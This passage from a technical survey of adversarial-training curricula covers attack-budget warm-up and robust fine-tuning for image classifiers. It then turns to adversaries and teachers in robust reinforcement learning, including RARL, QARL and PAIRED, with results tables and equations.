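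| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Delayed | 7.8 | 87.9% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Standard | 6.8 | 75.2% | 41.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Delayed | 3.7 | 74.4% | 41.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Standard | 6.9 | 44.2% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Delayed | 4.0 | 46.6% | 15.2% |
| MNIST, small network | Standard | 2.2 | 98.2% | 91.4% |
| MNIST, small network | Delayed | 1.9 | 98.2% | 91.9% |

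CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes. On both datasets, delaying attacks cut training time by more than 40%, while accuracy rose or fell by at most about two points, so the main reason to delay attacks is to save training time.

Attacks can also start too late. Developers usually cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, late in training. When Gupta and colleagues switched to attacks after this cut, the network could no longer adapt well, and its accuracy was lower on both clean and attacked inputs. A developer therefore can't just finish ordinary training and add a short adversarial phase with the same settings.

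Friendly training also saves time because its early attacks need few steps. It saves less as the network becomes more robust, because PGD then needs more steps to cause a misclassification.

### Warming up the perturbation budget

The schedules so far keep the budget fixed and change how hard the attacker searches within it. Developers can also start the budget itself at zero and increase it, which they call warm-up. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) gave a reason for doing this. A loss landscape is the loss plotted as a surface over all possible parameter values. Training moves downhill on this surface, and a large budget changes its shape.

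Their illustration is a model with a single parameter θ and a single input x = 1. Its loss is log(1 + e^{θx}), so training should make θ negative. If an attacker can shift x by up to ε, the worst-case loss is

$$L_\epsilon(\theta)=\log\left(1+e^{\,\theta+\epsilon|\theta|}\right)$$

With no attacker, the slope at θ = 0 is 0.5. With an attacker, the slope is (1 − ε)/2 just to the left of zero and (1 + ε)/2 just to the right. For ε = 0.6, these slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. Both are positive, so training still makes θ negative, though θ moves more slowly after passing zero. For ε = 1.2, the attacker can turn x = 1 into −0.2, so a negative θ no longer helps. The slopes are then −0.1 and 1.1, and the lowest point is θ = 0, where the model gives the same output for every input.

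Both effects also occur in larger models. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier with several classes, a large enough budget makes it optimal to give every input the same answer. For neural networks, they show that a tiny change in the parameters can completely change the worst attack, so the gradient can jump, and larger budgets allow larger jumps. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with a large budget had small gradients during the first 2,000 updates and barely moved from their random starting point. In the last 2,000 updates, the gradients were still large and the parameters kept fluctuating. Starting with a small budget can help the network move away from its starting point before a larger budget makes optimization difficult.

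They tested budgets that rose in a straight line or along a cosine curve, which starts and ends gently. They also tried a periodic schedule on CIFAR-10, in which both the budget and the learning rate start again after epochs 100 and 150 of 200. The algorithm saves the network at the end of each period and combines the predictions of all three. The results below are for straight-line schedules, tested with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

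| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, single model | Constant | 71.8% | 41.8% |
| VGG, single model | Warm-up | 76.4% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-18, single model | Constant | 81.4% | 42.7% |
| ResNet-18, single model | Warm-up | 81.5% | 44.3% |
| ResNet-18, three models | Constant | 79.0% | 49.7% |
| ResNet-18, three models | Periodic warm-up | 79.7% | 50.3% |

The periodic version scored about six points higher on robustness than the single ResNet-18 with warm-up, almost entirely because it restarts the learning rate and combines three models. The same procedure reached 49.7% with a constant budget, and scheduling the budget added only 0.6 points. On MNIST, warm-up also let training succeed over a wider range of learning rates, so developers would need less trial and error to find one that works.

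*Taming the Long Tail* (2026) still uses warm-up. Over the first part of training, it raises the attack budget for each class linearly from zero to a final value specific to that class. The paper's reason is that the network changes most between updates early on, so the attacks against it also change most then, and a small budget limits how far they can shift.

### Results under AutoAttack

The papers on curriculum, dynamic, friendly and delayed training relied on PGD and related attacks, which can make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two causes. With a fixed step size, PGD can stall before it finds the worst image. And when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss can become so small that the computer stores it as zero, so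 the attack can't tell how to change the image.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid these failures. Two of its four attacks are versions of AutoPGD, which halves its step size when progress slows and continues from the best image so far. One version uses a new loss that stays the same when all the network's scores are scaled up. One of the other two attacks needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was lower by more than 10 points.

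Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, then tested two kinds of schedule on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, keeping all other settings the same:

| Schedule | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength throughout | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| Friendly training | 86.5% | 52.7% | 46.6% |
| Budget warm-up over 10 epochs | 82.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% |

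Friendly training gained four points of clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy fell one point under PGD and two under AutoAttack, so the weaker attack revealed only half of the loss. Two other timings of the same method lost about two and a half points under AutoAttack. Lowering the weight in TRADES from 5 to 2 exchanges robustness for clean accuracy at a similar rate, without any schedule. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but friendly training may be mostly another way to choose a point on the same trade-off.

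Pang and colleagues found that warm-up made almost no difference to any of the three measures, whether it lasted 10, 15 or 20 epochs. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues had found that it raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points for the same architecture. The results may differ because Liu's group tested the single models as they stood after 200 epochs, while Pang's group kept the version with the best accuracy under PGD. Adversarially trained networks often overfit late in training, and warm-up may have reduced overfitting that choosing the best version already avoids.

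Pang and colleagues also found that a slightly different weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, could change robust accuracy by more than seven points. Most gains from schedules are smaller than that, so comparisons between papers with different settings are weak evidence about the schedules. The survey by Bai and colleagues lists robust accuracies of 69.3% for curriculum training, 49.9% for friendly training and 42.4% for dynamic training. These figures come from three networks and several test attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

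### Fine-tuning a network that was never attacked

Many developers download a network pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tune it on a smaller one. Nearly all such networks are non-robust, because their original training included no attacks. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of adding adversarial training during fine-tuning. It uses six pretrained networks and five small image collections: birds, dogs, cars, aircraft and a broad mix of objects.

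Fine-tuning often failed when attacks used the full budget from the start. Even a budget of 1 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and for two of the networks a budget of 4 always lowered it by at least 10 points. Some networks ended with clean accuracy below 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning improves accuracy from the first epoch, but under attack the improvement came late, and the longer the delay, the worse the final accuracy. Over 50 epochs at a budget of 4, one network's accuracy on held-out images passed 5% around epoch 10 for the mixed objects, around epoch 25 for the cars and only after epoch 30 for the aircraft.

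Their remedy, epsilon-scheduling, multiplies the target budget by a factor α(t) that depends on the epoch t:

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

With T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37, the network trains on unaltered images for about the first quarter of the schedule, on steadily stronger attacks for the next half, and on full-budget attacks for the last quarter.

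Ngnawé and colleagues also introduced a measure called expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\epsilon]}=\frac{1}{\epsilon}\int_0^{\epsilon}\mathrm{Acc}_e\,de$$

Acc_e is the accuracy when the attacker has budget e. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 80% on unaltered images to 40% at the full budget, expected robustness would be 60%. A network that stayed near 80% for most of the range and then dropped sharply to 40% would score higher, even though its clean and robust accuracy would be the same.

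They checked some of the results for Swin, a transformer network, with AutoAttack:

| Data and target budget | Schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Expected robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 4 | Fixed | 7.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Aircraft, 4 | Epsilon-scheduling | 73.8% | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| Aircraft, 8 | Fixed | 4.2% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Aircraft, 8 | Epsilon-scheduling | 69.2% | 21.5% | 44.5% |
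| Cars, 4 | Fixed | 60.2% | 29.9% | 45.0% |
| Cars, 4 | Epsilon-scheduling | 84.7% | 42.0% | 66.2% |

These gains are too large for a weak test attack to explain. Tuning doesn't explain them either, because Ngnawé and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed budget and reused them for the schedule. The schedule improved clean accuracy and expected robustness in all 30 combinations of network and data, at both target budgets. But with a target of 4, the fixed budget gave better robust accuracy at the full budget in 9 of the 30 cases, mostly where fine-tuning had not failed in the first place. For example, for Swin on the mixed objects, the schedule raised clean accuracy from 80.0% to 85.4% but lowered robust accuracy from 57.2% to 56.4%.

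Expected robustness rises in that case, from 69.2% to 72.0%, but whether that is an improvement depends on the threat. The measure suits a system whose inputs carry alterations of many sizes, including none. An attacker who has decided to alter an image has little reason to use only part of the budget, so robust accuracy at the full budget is the better guide against that attacker. Ngnawé and colleagues note that developers can replace the even weighting with one that fits their application.

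The speed of the increase mattered most. With Swin on the cars and a target budget of 4, going straight from no attacks to the full budget at epoch 12 destroyed what the network had learned, and its final clean accuracy was 1.9%. Spreading the same increase over epochs 12 to 30 gave 83.0% clean and 47.3% robust accuracy. Raising the budget later, from epoch 25 to epoch 50, gave 84.3% clean accuracy but only 24.8% robust accuracy, because the network trained on strong attacks only briefly.

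The abrupt switch used by Gupta and colleagues worked for networks trained from scratch, but their result doesn't hold for fine-tuning. The reason is unclear. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that near a non-robust pretrained network, changes that lower the loss on ordinary images can raise the loss on attacked ones. A gradual schedule seems to lead to a different solution, with a low loss on ordinary images and a similar loss on attacked ones.

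Developers can also automate the timing, so that the attack budget starts to rise once accuracy on held-out images levels off and keeps rising until training ends. For Swin on the aircraft dataset with a target budget of 4, this gave 73.3% clean accuracy and 29.4% robust accuracy under AutoPGD, compared with 73.8% and 32.0% for the fixed schedule.

The schedule is less useful when the pretrained network is already robust. With a robust version of Swin and the same data and budget, it raised clean accuracy from 74.0% to 77.2% but cut robust accuracy by more, from 56.5% to 49.9%. That network could train at the full budget from the first epoch.

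## How can an adversary toughen a trained agent without making it play too safe?

An image classifier handles each picture separately, but an agent's actions affect what happens to it next. A robot that stumbles now may fall a second later, so an adversary can choose when to push as well as how hard. The robot may respond by learning a better way to walk, or by moving so carefully that nothing upsets it. Both can earn a good score while the adversary is present, so to detect excessive caution, researchers also have to test the agent without the adversary and compare it with one from ordinary training.

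### Training against a second agent

Pinto and colleagues developed robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) so that policies learned in a simulator would work on real robots, whose mass and friction never quite match the simulator's. Extra friction acts on a robot like a force against its motion, so they reasoned that a robot trained to withstand forces would also cope with such mismatches.

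The robot and the adversary both start with random policies and take turns learning. The adversary observes the same state as the robot and applies forces at points the developers chose. In one task, a cart had to keep a pole upright. When the cart was already moving fast, the trained adversary pushed the pole in the same direction, so the cart had to speed up further or let the pole fall. The cart could have countered a push the other way more easily, by slowing down.

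Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with the same learning algorithm and no adversary. The best policy from each group earned these average rewards when nothing disturbed the robot:

| Task | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,614 | 3,590 |
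| Walker (two legs) | 5,418 | 5,854 |

RARL gained 7 to 8% on two tasks and lost about 1% on two others, so these robots show no sign of excessive caution. Pinto and colleagues also trained a new adversary against each finished policy. The RARL policies performed better against these adversaries, but the paper plots the results without giving numbers. They also performed better when the robot's mass or the friction differed from training.

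### Three ways a single adversary can do harm

Later researchers found RARL less reliable. One danger is that optimising for the worst case can make the policy over-conservative. Suppose a robot can either run or shuffle. Running earns 100 points undisturbed and 20 under the strongest permitted push, while shuffling earns 60 and 50. Training for the worst case favours shuffling, but running earns more on average unless such pushes occur in more than 57% of attempts. The choice of permitted forces therefore matters a great deal. In a helicopter example from Dong and colleagues, the adversary could create physically impossible conditions.

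A strong adversary can also prevent the agent from learning at all. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) tested RARL on a version of the cart task with sparse rewards, where the agent rarely receives any signal that it is doing well. The adversary could easily keep the agent from earning those rewards, and RARL did notably badly. For a swinging two-part arm, they had to limit the adversary's force to 0.0005 in the simulator's units, compared with 1 for the walking robots, because larger forces made the agent's policy collapse. An adversary that designs whole tasks can similarly block learning by setting unsolvable ones.

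The third danger is overfitting to one opponent. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or south. If the wind always blows from the north in a given situation, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south. Adding randomness to the adversary's force at each moment does not help, because the robot learns that the gusts cancel out on average. It never learns to prepare for a strong, steady wind from an unknown direction.

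To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues repeated training from different random starting points and swapped the adversaries between runs. Agents trained against a single adversary scored well against it but far worse against one from another run, although both adversaries had the same maximum strength. An agent can therefore score well at the end of training and still be defeated by another permitted attack.

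### Populations of adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues address this by training several adversaries alongside the agent. The algorithm picks one at random for each attempt, and each adversary learns only from the attempts it took part in. The adversaries start with different random parameters, but the objective has no term to keep them different. If the agent becomes too specialised against one adversary, another can gain by attacking in a different way.

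Agents trained against three adversaries did well even after a swap. Weaker adversaries could also have produced this result, so the researchers tested the agents on robots whose body parts had unusual combinations of high and low friction. In these tests no adversary was present. The average rewards over eight combinations were as follows:

| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant (four legs) |
|---|---|---|---|
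| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random mass and friction | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries helped most on the hopper. In a second set of tests, which changed the robot's overall mass and friction, training the hopper against one adversary lowered its reward by 7% compared with no adversary, while training against three raised it by 73%. Performance on the hopper peaked at about three adversaries, possibly because adding more left each one with less experience to learn from when the total amount of training stayed the same.

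The last row shows domain randomisation, in which the developer draws a new mass and friction for every attempt instead of training an adversary. It worked best on the hopper and the ant but lowered the half-cheetah's reward by about a third. The half-cheetah had learned to do well on very slippery ground and did worse elsewhere. Varying the training conditions can therefore lower ordinary performance even without an adversary.

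Vinitsky and colleagues' tests show better performance on altered robots. They do not report a separate score for the unaltered robot without an adversary, so the tests cannot show how much the adversary population raised or lowered ordinary performance.

### Averaging over the worst few

A population does not by itself make training less pessimistic. Dong and colleagues prove that if the agent still prepares only for the worst member, adding adversaries leaves the best solution unchanged. It just makes the worst case easier to find. Averaging over the whole population has the opposite weakness, because many mild adversaries can hide a failure against a dangerous one. They therefore train the agent on its average reward against the k worst adversaries out of m:

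$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in I_k} R(\theta,\phi_i)$$

Here θ is the agent's parameters and φᵢ is adversary i's parameters. R is the agent's expected total reward against that adversary, and I_k is the set of k adversaries against which the agent currently does worst.

The following invented scores, for one extreme adversary and nine milder ones, show how the choice of average can change the preferred policy:

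| Policy | Against the extreme adversary | Against each other adversary | Worst case | Average of worst three | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 50 | **50** | 50 | 50 |
| Balanced | 40 | 90 | 40 | **73** | 85 |
| Reckless | 0 | 100 | 0 | 67 | **90** |

The experiments used ten adversaries (m = 10) and selected three at a time (k = 3). Each round, the algorithm measures the agent's reward against all ten and trains only the three most damaging. It then measures again and trains the agent against the three that are now most damaging.

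Dong and colleagues compared this method with RARL and with a population whose members all count equally. To find each finished agent's worst case, they trained new adversaries against it. Rewards are on a normalised scale, where higher is better:

| Task and test | No adversary in training | RARL | Population | Worst three of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, undisturbed | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
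| Hopper, worst adversary | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-cheetah, undisturbed | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Half-cheetah, worst adversary | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker, undisturbed | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker, worst adversary | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Against the worst adversary, the new method beat RARL by about 0.3 on every task, and it did at least as well as RARL when nothing disturbed the robot. But RARL had reduced performance without disturbances by at most 0.05 on these tasks, so there was little excessive caution to remove. On the hopper and half-cheetah, the new method also outperformed ordinary training when tested without disturbances, which suggests that the agents learned the task better overall.

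The population's undisturbed score on the walker, 0.43, was half that of ordinary training. This may have been a training failure rather than extreme caution, because the population scored 0.90 on the same test when Dong and colleagues used a different learning algorithm. With that algorithm, RARL also matched the new method on the hopper. RARL scored 0.97 undisturbed and 0.88 against the worst adversary, while the new method scored 0.97 and 0.87. The new method kept its lead against the worst adversary on the other two tasks.

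Averaging might also fail to prevent excessive caution, because the adversaries keep learning and the three worst could all converge on the same extreme attack. Their average would then equal the worst case, and the agent would be under the same pressure to play safe. Training only three of the ten adversaries in each round may help keep them different. When Dong and colleagues trained all ten in every round, the hopper's score against the worst adversary fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and its undisturbed score fell from 0.95 to 0.86.

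### An adversary that starts out clumsy

Reddi and colleagues keep a single adversary but make it choose badly at first. They borrow the idea of bounded rationality from game theory, where it describes players who usually pick good moves but sometimes make mistakes. In their method, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), the adversary picks action a in state s with probability

$$\nu(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\left(-\frac{J(s,a)}{\alpha}\right)$$

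J(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect after that action, and α is the temperature. Suppose one push would leave the agent with 8 points and another with 10. At a temperature of 10, the adversary picks the more harmful push 55% of the time, which is close to random. This rises to 88% at a temperature of 1 and nearly 100% at 0.1. As α approaches zero, the adversary becomes fully rational and the problem becomes the same as in RARL.

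QARL ties the temperature to the agent's progress. The algorithm draws temperatures from a probability distribution p, and after each round it moves this distribution towards a target concentrated near zero:

$$\min_{p}\ D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{target}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim p}[J(\alpha)]\ \ge\ \xi,\qquad D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{old}})\ \le\ d$$

D measures how far one distribution is from another. The first condition requires the agent's expected reward against the adversary, J(α), to stay above a threshold ξ. The second caps each change at d so the adversary doesn't improve too suddenly. When d was too large, the agent couldn't adapt to the jumps, but when it was too small, training ended before the adversary had become fully rational.

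The threshold guards against collapse but not excessive caution. Reddi and colleagues set it at 5 for the hopper and describe any reward below that as catastrophically poor. The threshold also applies only to rewards earned with the adversary present, so an agent that became slow and careful could still pass.

To see whether rationality was the right thing to schedule, they built a second version that used the same rule to raise the adversary's maximum force. This resembles the budget warm-up that developers use for classifiers. The results below are averages over 15 simulated control tasks, compared with an agent trained without an adversary:

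| Method | What changes during training | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | Nothing | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Force curriculum | Maximum force | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | Rationality | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Raising the force gradually did worse on both measures than using full force throughout. An older method, which used a different kind of adversary and raised the force on a fixed schedule, also lost performance (−18.0%) but gained robustness (+11.7%). One possible reason for QARL's advantage is that a clumsy adversary can push hard from the start without consistently blocking the agent. A weak but rational adversary always pushes where it does the most damage, and the agent meets no large disturbance until later.

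The paper does not clearly define its first measure, "performance". Its description of the tests implies that this means reward against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished agent, but the discussion also calls it nominal performance, which usually means reward without an adversary. If the first reading is right, the paper gives results for the unaltered task without an adversary only in charts for individual tasks, with no overall figure. The robustness tests offer indirect evidence about excessive caution. They changed properties such as mass and friction but included no adversary, so a very cautious agent would probably have done badly in them.

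In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. RARL converged to a poor policy and did not solve the task. The QARL robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground while moving the others towards the goal, and it withstood winds up to four times as strong as those in training.

### Advancing only when the agent is ready

The adversaries discussed so far push the agent or interfere with its actions. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, study attackers who alter what the agent sees. Their agents play Atari games from images of the screen, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, as in attacks on image classifiers.

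A simple curriculum, which raised the budget by 1/255 after each training run, did not produce agents that could withstand strong attacks. Training results varied a great deal between runs, and one bad run could spoil everything that followed. Wu and Vorobeychik therefore added two rules. For each budget, the algorithm trains up to three or five copies of the agent and continues from the best one. This is the "bootstrapped" part, and it ranks the copies by

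$$V=R_{\text{nominal}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(R_{\epsilon_i}+R_{\epsilon_{i-1}}\right)$$

where R_nominal is the reward without an attack, and the other two terms are the rewards under attacks at the current and previous budgets. Half of the weight therefore goes to ordinary play. Wu and Vorobeychik found that agents with a high ordinary reward were also more stable in later stages.

The "opportunistic" rule sets how far to raise the attack budget. The agent must first reach a minimum reward without an attack. If it does, the algorithm tests it against stronger attacks than those it has trained on, and skips every budget the agent can already withstand. In the game BankHeist, for example, the agent needs 1,200 points without an attack and 1,000 under attack. Unlike QARL's threshold, the no-attack minimum directly checks whether the agent has lost ordinary performance.

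The table gives average rewards in three games, without an attack and under the strongest attack tested. In Pong, 21 is a perfect score and −21 a total defeat.

| Training | Pong: none | Pong: 25/255 | Freeway: none | Freeway: 20/255 | BankHeist: none | BankHeist: 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.0 | −21.0 | 33.9 | 0 | 1,326 | 0 |
| Fixed budget | 20.8 | −21.0 | 32.4 | 0 | 1,271 | 0 |
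| Simple curriculum | 21.0 | −21.0 | 32.8 | 0 | 1,311 | 0 |
| Best of several runs | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 17.4 | 1,286 | 251 |
| Best of several runs, with skipping | 21.0 | 20.9 | 34.0 | 20.8 | 1,308 | 587 |

With skipping, the agents lost at most 1.4% of their ordinary reward and became much harder to defeat. Skipping also cut the number of training runs across four games from 213 to about 105. A further variant trained the agent first with mathematical bounds on the effect of an attack, and then with actual attacks. In BankHeist, this raised the reward under the strongest attack to 962, but the reward without an attack fell to 1,215, about 8% below ordinary training.

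The curriculum rules don't account for all of the improvement. The agents in the last two rows started from a model that could already withstand attacks of up to 3/255, while the fixed budget and the simple curriculum started from an ordinary agent. The bootstrapped method also had many more training runs than the fixed budget, which had one.

Wu and Vorobeychik's experiments with two other games avoid the first problem and give mixed results. These agents used a more stable learning algorithm, so one run per budget was enough. In FruitBot, a fixed budget and the curriculum did about equally well, and both slightly improved ordinary play. In Jumper, on the levels used for training, an ordinary agent scored 8.7 without an attack and 2.9 under attacks of 40/255. Training at a fixed budget reduced the first score to 7.6 and raised the second only to 3.5. Three curriculum agents that started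 from the ordinary one scored 8.7 to 9.1 without an attack and 6.0 to 7.8 under attack. The Jumper curriculum took four training runs and the fixed budget took one, so some of the difference may come from the extra training.

### A drone with false position signals

In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) used a curriculum to train a simulated drone to reach a destination while avoiding other aircraft. An attacker can send the drone false satellite signals (spoofing) so that it misjudges its position.

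Panda and colleagues first trained the drone against an adversary that interfered with its actions, much as in RARL. As the adversary's share of control rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the drone's rewards fell and varied more. They continued from the version trained at 0.1 because attacks on its observations shifted the errors in its reward predictions the least. They then altered the drone's observations with projected gradient descent, the standard attack on classifiers, and raised the attack budget from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.25.

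At each step, the method tries to keep the drone's value estimates stable. The agent's critic predicts future rewards, and its errors show up when the next reward arrives. Training adjusts the critic so that the distribution of these errors under the new attack stays close to that of the previous step. The idea is that attacks that look nothing alike may still disturb the critic in similar ways. Panda and colleagues derive a bound on how much reward the agent loses under an unfamiliar attack, but the bound is useful only if that attack produces errors similar to those in the last stage of training.

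The curriculum-trained drone never met spoofing during training. When false signals shifted its apparent position by a constant amount, it completed 99 to 100% of its missions at every level of air traffic, compared with 20 to 24% for the best of the other robust methods. An agent trained without an adversary did better than several of those robust methods, though considerably worse than the curriculum-trained drone. Training against the wrong kind of attack can therefore leave an agent worse off than training against none. Panda and colleagues chose the version trained up to a budget of 4 after comparing several on the drone task, so its results may be slightly better than they would be on a new task.

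A mission counted as a success if the drone arrived within 500 steps, even if it had come too close to another aircraft. The drones that failed under the other methods had therefore run out of time, often on long, inefficient routes. When the attacker instead changed the false position gradually to make obstacles seem further away, most drones arrived, and the curriculum cut the median number of steps by up to 22% compared with the best other robust method. Because all of these flights took place under spoofing, they show that the drone wasted less time when attacked, but not whether the curriculum made it more cautious when its position signals were correct.

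## Can an adversary be made to set tasks that are hard but solvable?

An adversary that pushes a robot or falsifies its readings leaves the task unchanged, but developers can also let an algorithm design the task, for example by choosing where the walls of a maze go. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named this approach unsupervised environment design in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. The developer supplies an environment with some features left open, and a program called the teacher fills them in to create a level. The agent being trained, called the student, practises on these levels, and the teacher can use the student's results to choose the next ones.

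The adversarial pressure on the student depends on the teacher's goal. A teacher that earns reward whenever the student fails can wall off the exit.

### Random levels, lowest return or highest regret

The simplest teacher picks levels at random, which is the domain randomisation of the previous section. It takes no account of the student's progress, and randomly placed blocks rarely form anything like a real maze. A minimax teacher picks the levels on which the student's return, its total reward in one attempt, is lowest. Dennis and colleagues proposed a teacher that instead maximises the student's regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the return the student gets:

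$$\text{Regret}_{\ell}(\pi)=U_{\ell}(\pi^{*}_{\ell})-U_{\ell}(\pi)$$

Here ℓ is the level, π is the student's policy, U is the expected return and π* is the best policy for that level. Suppose there are three levels, and the score of a second, more skilful student stands in for the best achievable return:

| Level | Student | Second student | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
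| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

A random teacher spends a third of the training on each level. The return-minimising teacher picks A, where the student never receives a reward to learn from. The regret-maximising teacher picks B, which the second student's score shows is solvable. Once the student also scores 0.8 on B, the estimated regret there is zero and the teacher has to find another level. Difficulty therefore rises with the student's skill, without the developer having to schedule it.

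The same change of goal can make the student less cautious. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, while a bolder policy scores 100 on one and −1 on the other:

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Bold | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

As with the shuffling robot, training for the best worst-case score favours the cautious policy, which gives up 100 points to avoid losing 1. Training for the smallest worst-case regret favours the bold one. Dennis and colleagues prove a general version of this result for tasks in which the gap between success and failure is larger than the differences within each. If some policy succeeds on every solvable level, any policy that minimises the largest regret does so too. Neither random levels nor worst-case training gives this guarantee.

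### PAIRED

In practice, nobody knows the best achievable return on a newly invented level. Dennis and colleagues estimate it by training a second student, the antagonist, alongside the first. Their algorithm, PAIRED (protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design), repeats four steps:

1. The teacher builds a maze. It places the student's starting point, then the goal, then the blocks one at a time.
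2. The student and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three. The teacher and the antagonist learn to increase the regret, and the student learns to reduce it.

In an unsolvable maze both students score zero, so the teacher gains nothing from building one. If reaching the goal faster gives a higher reward, the antagonist scores highest on short routes, so the teacher does best with the easiest maze that the other student still fails.

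Training is not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium in which the teacher and antagonist jointly play their best response, but if it does, the student's policy minimises the largest regret.

Dennis and colleagues tested the students on human-designed mazes that none had seen in training. In a maze called Labyrinth, PAIRED students reached the goal in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% after return-minimising training and none after training on random levels. In a harder maze, called Maze, PAIRED students succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none. Each figure covers five training runs with ten attempts per run.

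Another experiment compared PAIRED with a minimax adversary on the one-legged hopper. Over 300 rounds of training, the limit on the adversary's force rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength. This schedule only delayed the collapse under the minimax adversary, which drove the robot's reward to zero once it reached full strength and kept it there for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary could use the same force but gained nothing from making the task impossible, and its students coped better with changes in mass and friction.

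### Replacing the learned teacher with random search

Later comparisons were less favourable to PAIRED. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that in the original maze experiments the random teacher could place only 25 blocks, half as many as PAIRED. When both could place 50, students trained on random mazes did better than those trained with PAIRED.

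According to *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a learned teacher is hard to train because it receives a reward only after it has designed a whole level, and because the same level earns a different reward later as both students change. In mazes, the teacher often settles on a narrow range of designs before training is complete.

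In a car-racing game, the teacher found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the student couldn't, and the student never caught up. The tracks became simpler after about 2 million training steps, but the antagonist still did better on them, so the teacher was still rewarded for regret. After 5 million steps, the student couldn't drive even a simple round track. The regret estimate rules out levels that neither the antagonist nor the student can solve, but it doesn't ensure that the student can learn from the levels that remain.

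Jiang and colleagues drop the learned teacher and build on an earlier method, prioritised level replay. A generator produces random levels, and the algorithm tests the student on each one and estimates the student's regret. It stores the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer and replays them, updating the estimates as the student improves. The generator uses no information about the student, so all the adversarial pressure comes from the choice of which levels to replay.

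In the original version, the student also learned from the new random levels while the algorithm was testing them. Jiang and colleagues found that this weakens the guarantee. Suppose a share p of training uses replayed levels and the rest uses random ones. At equilibrium, the student's largest regret can then exceed the smallest possible value by up to

$$2\,(B^{+}-B^{-})(1-p)$$

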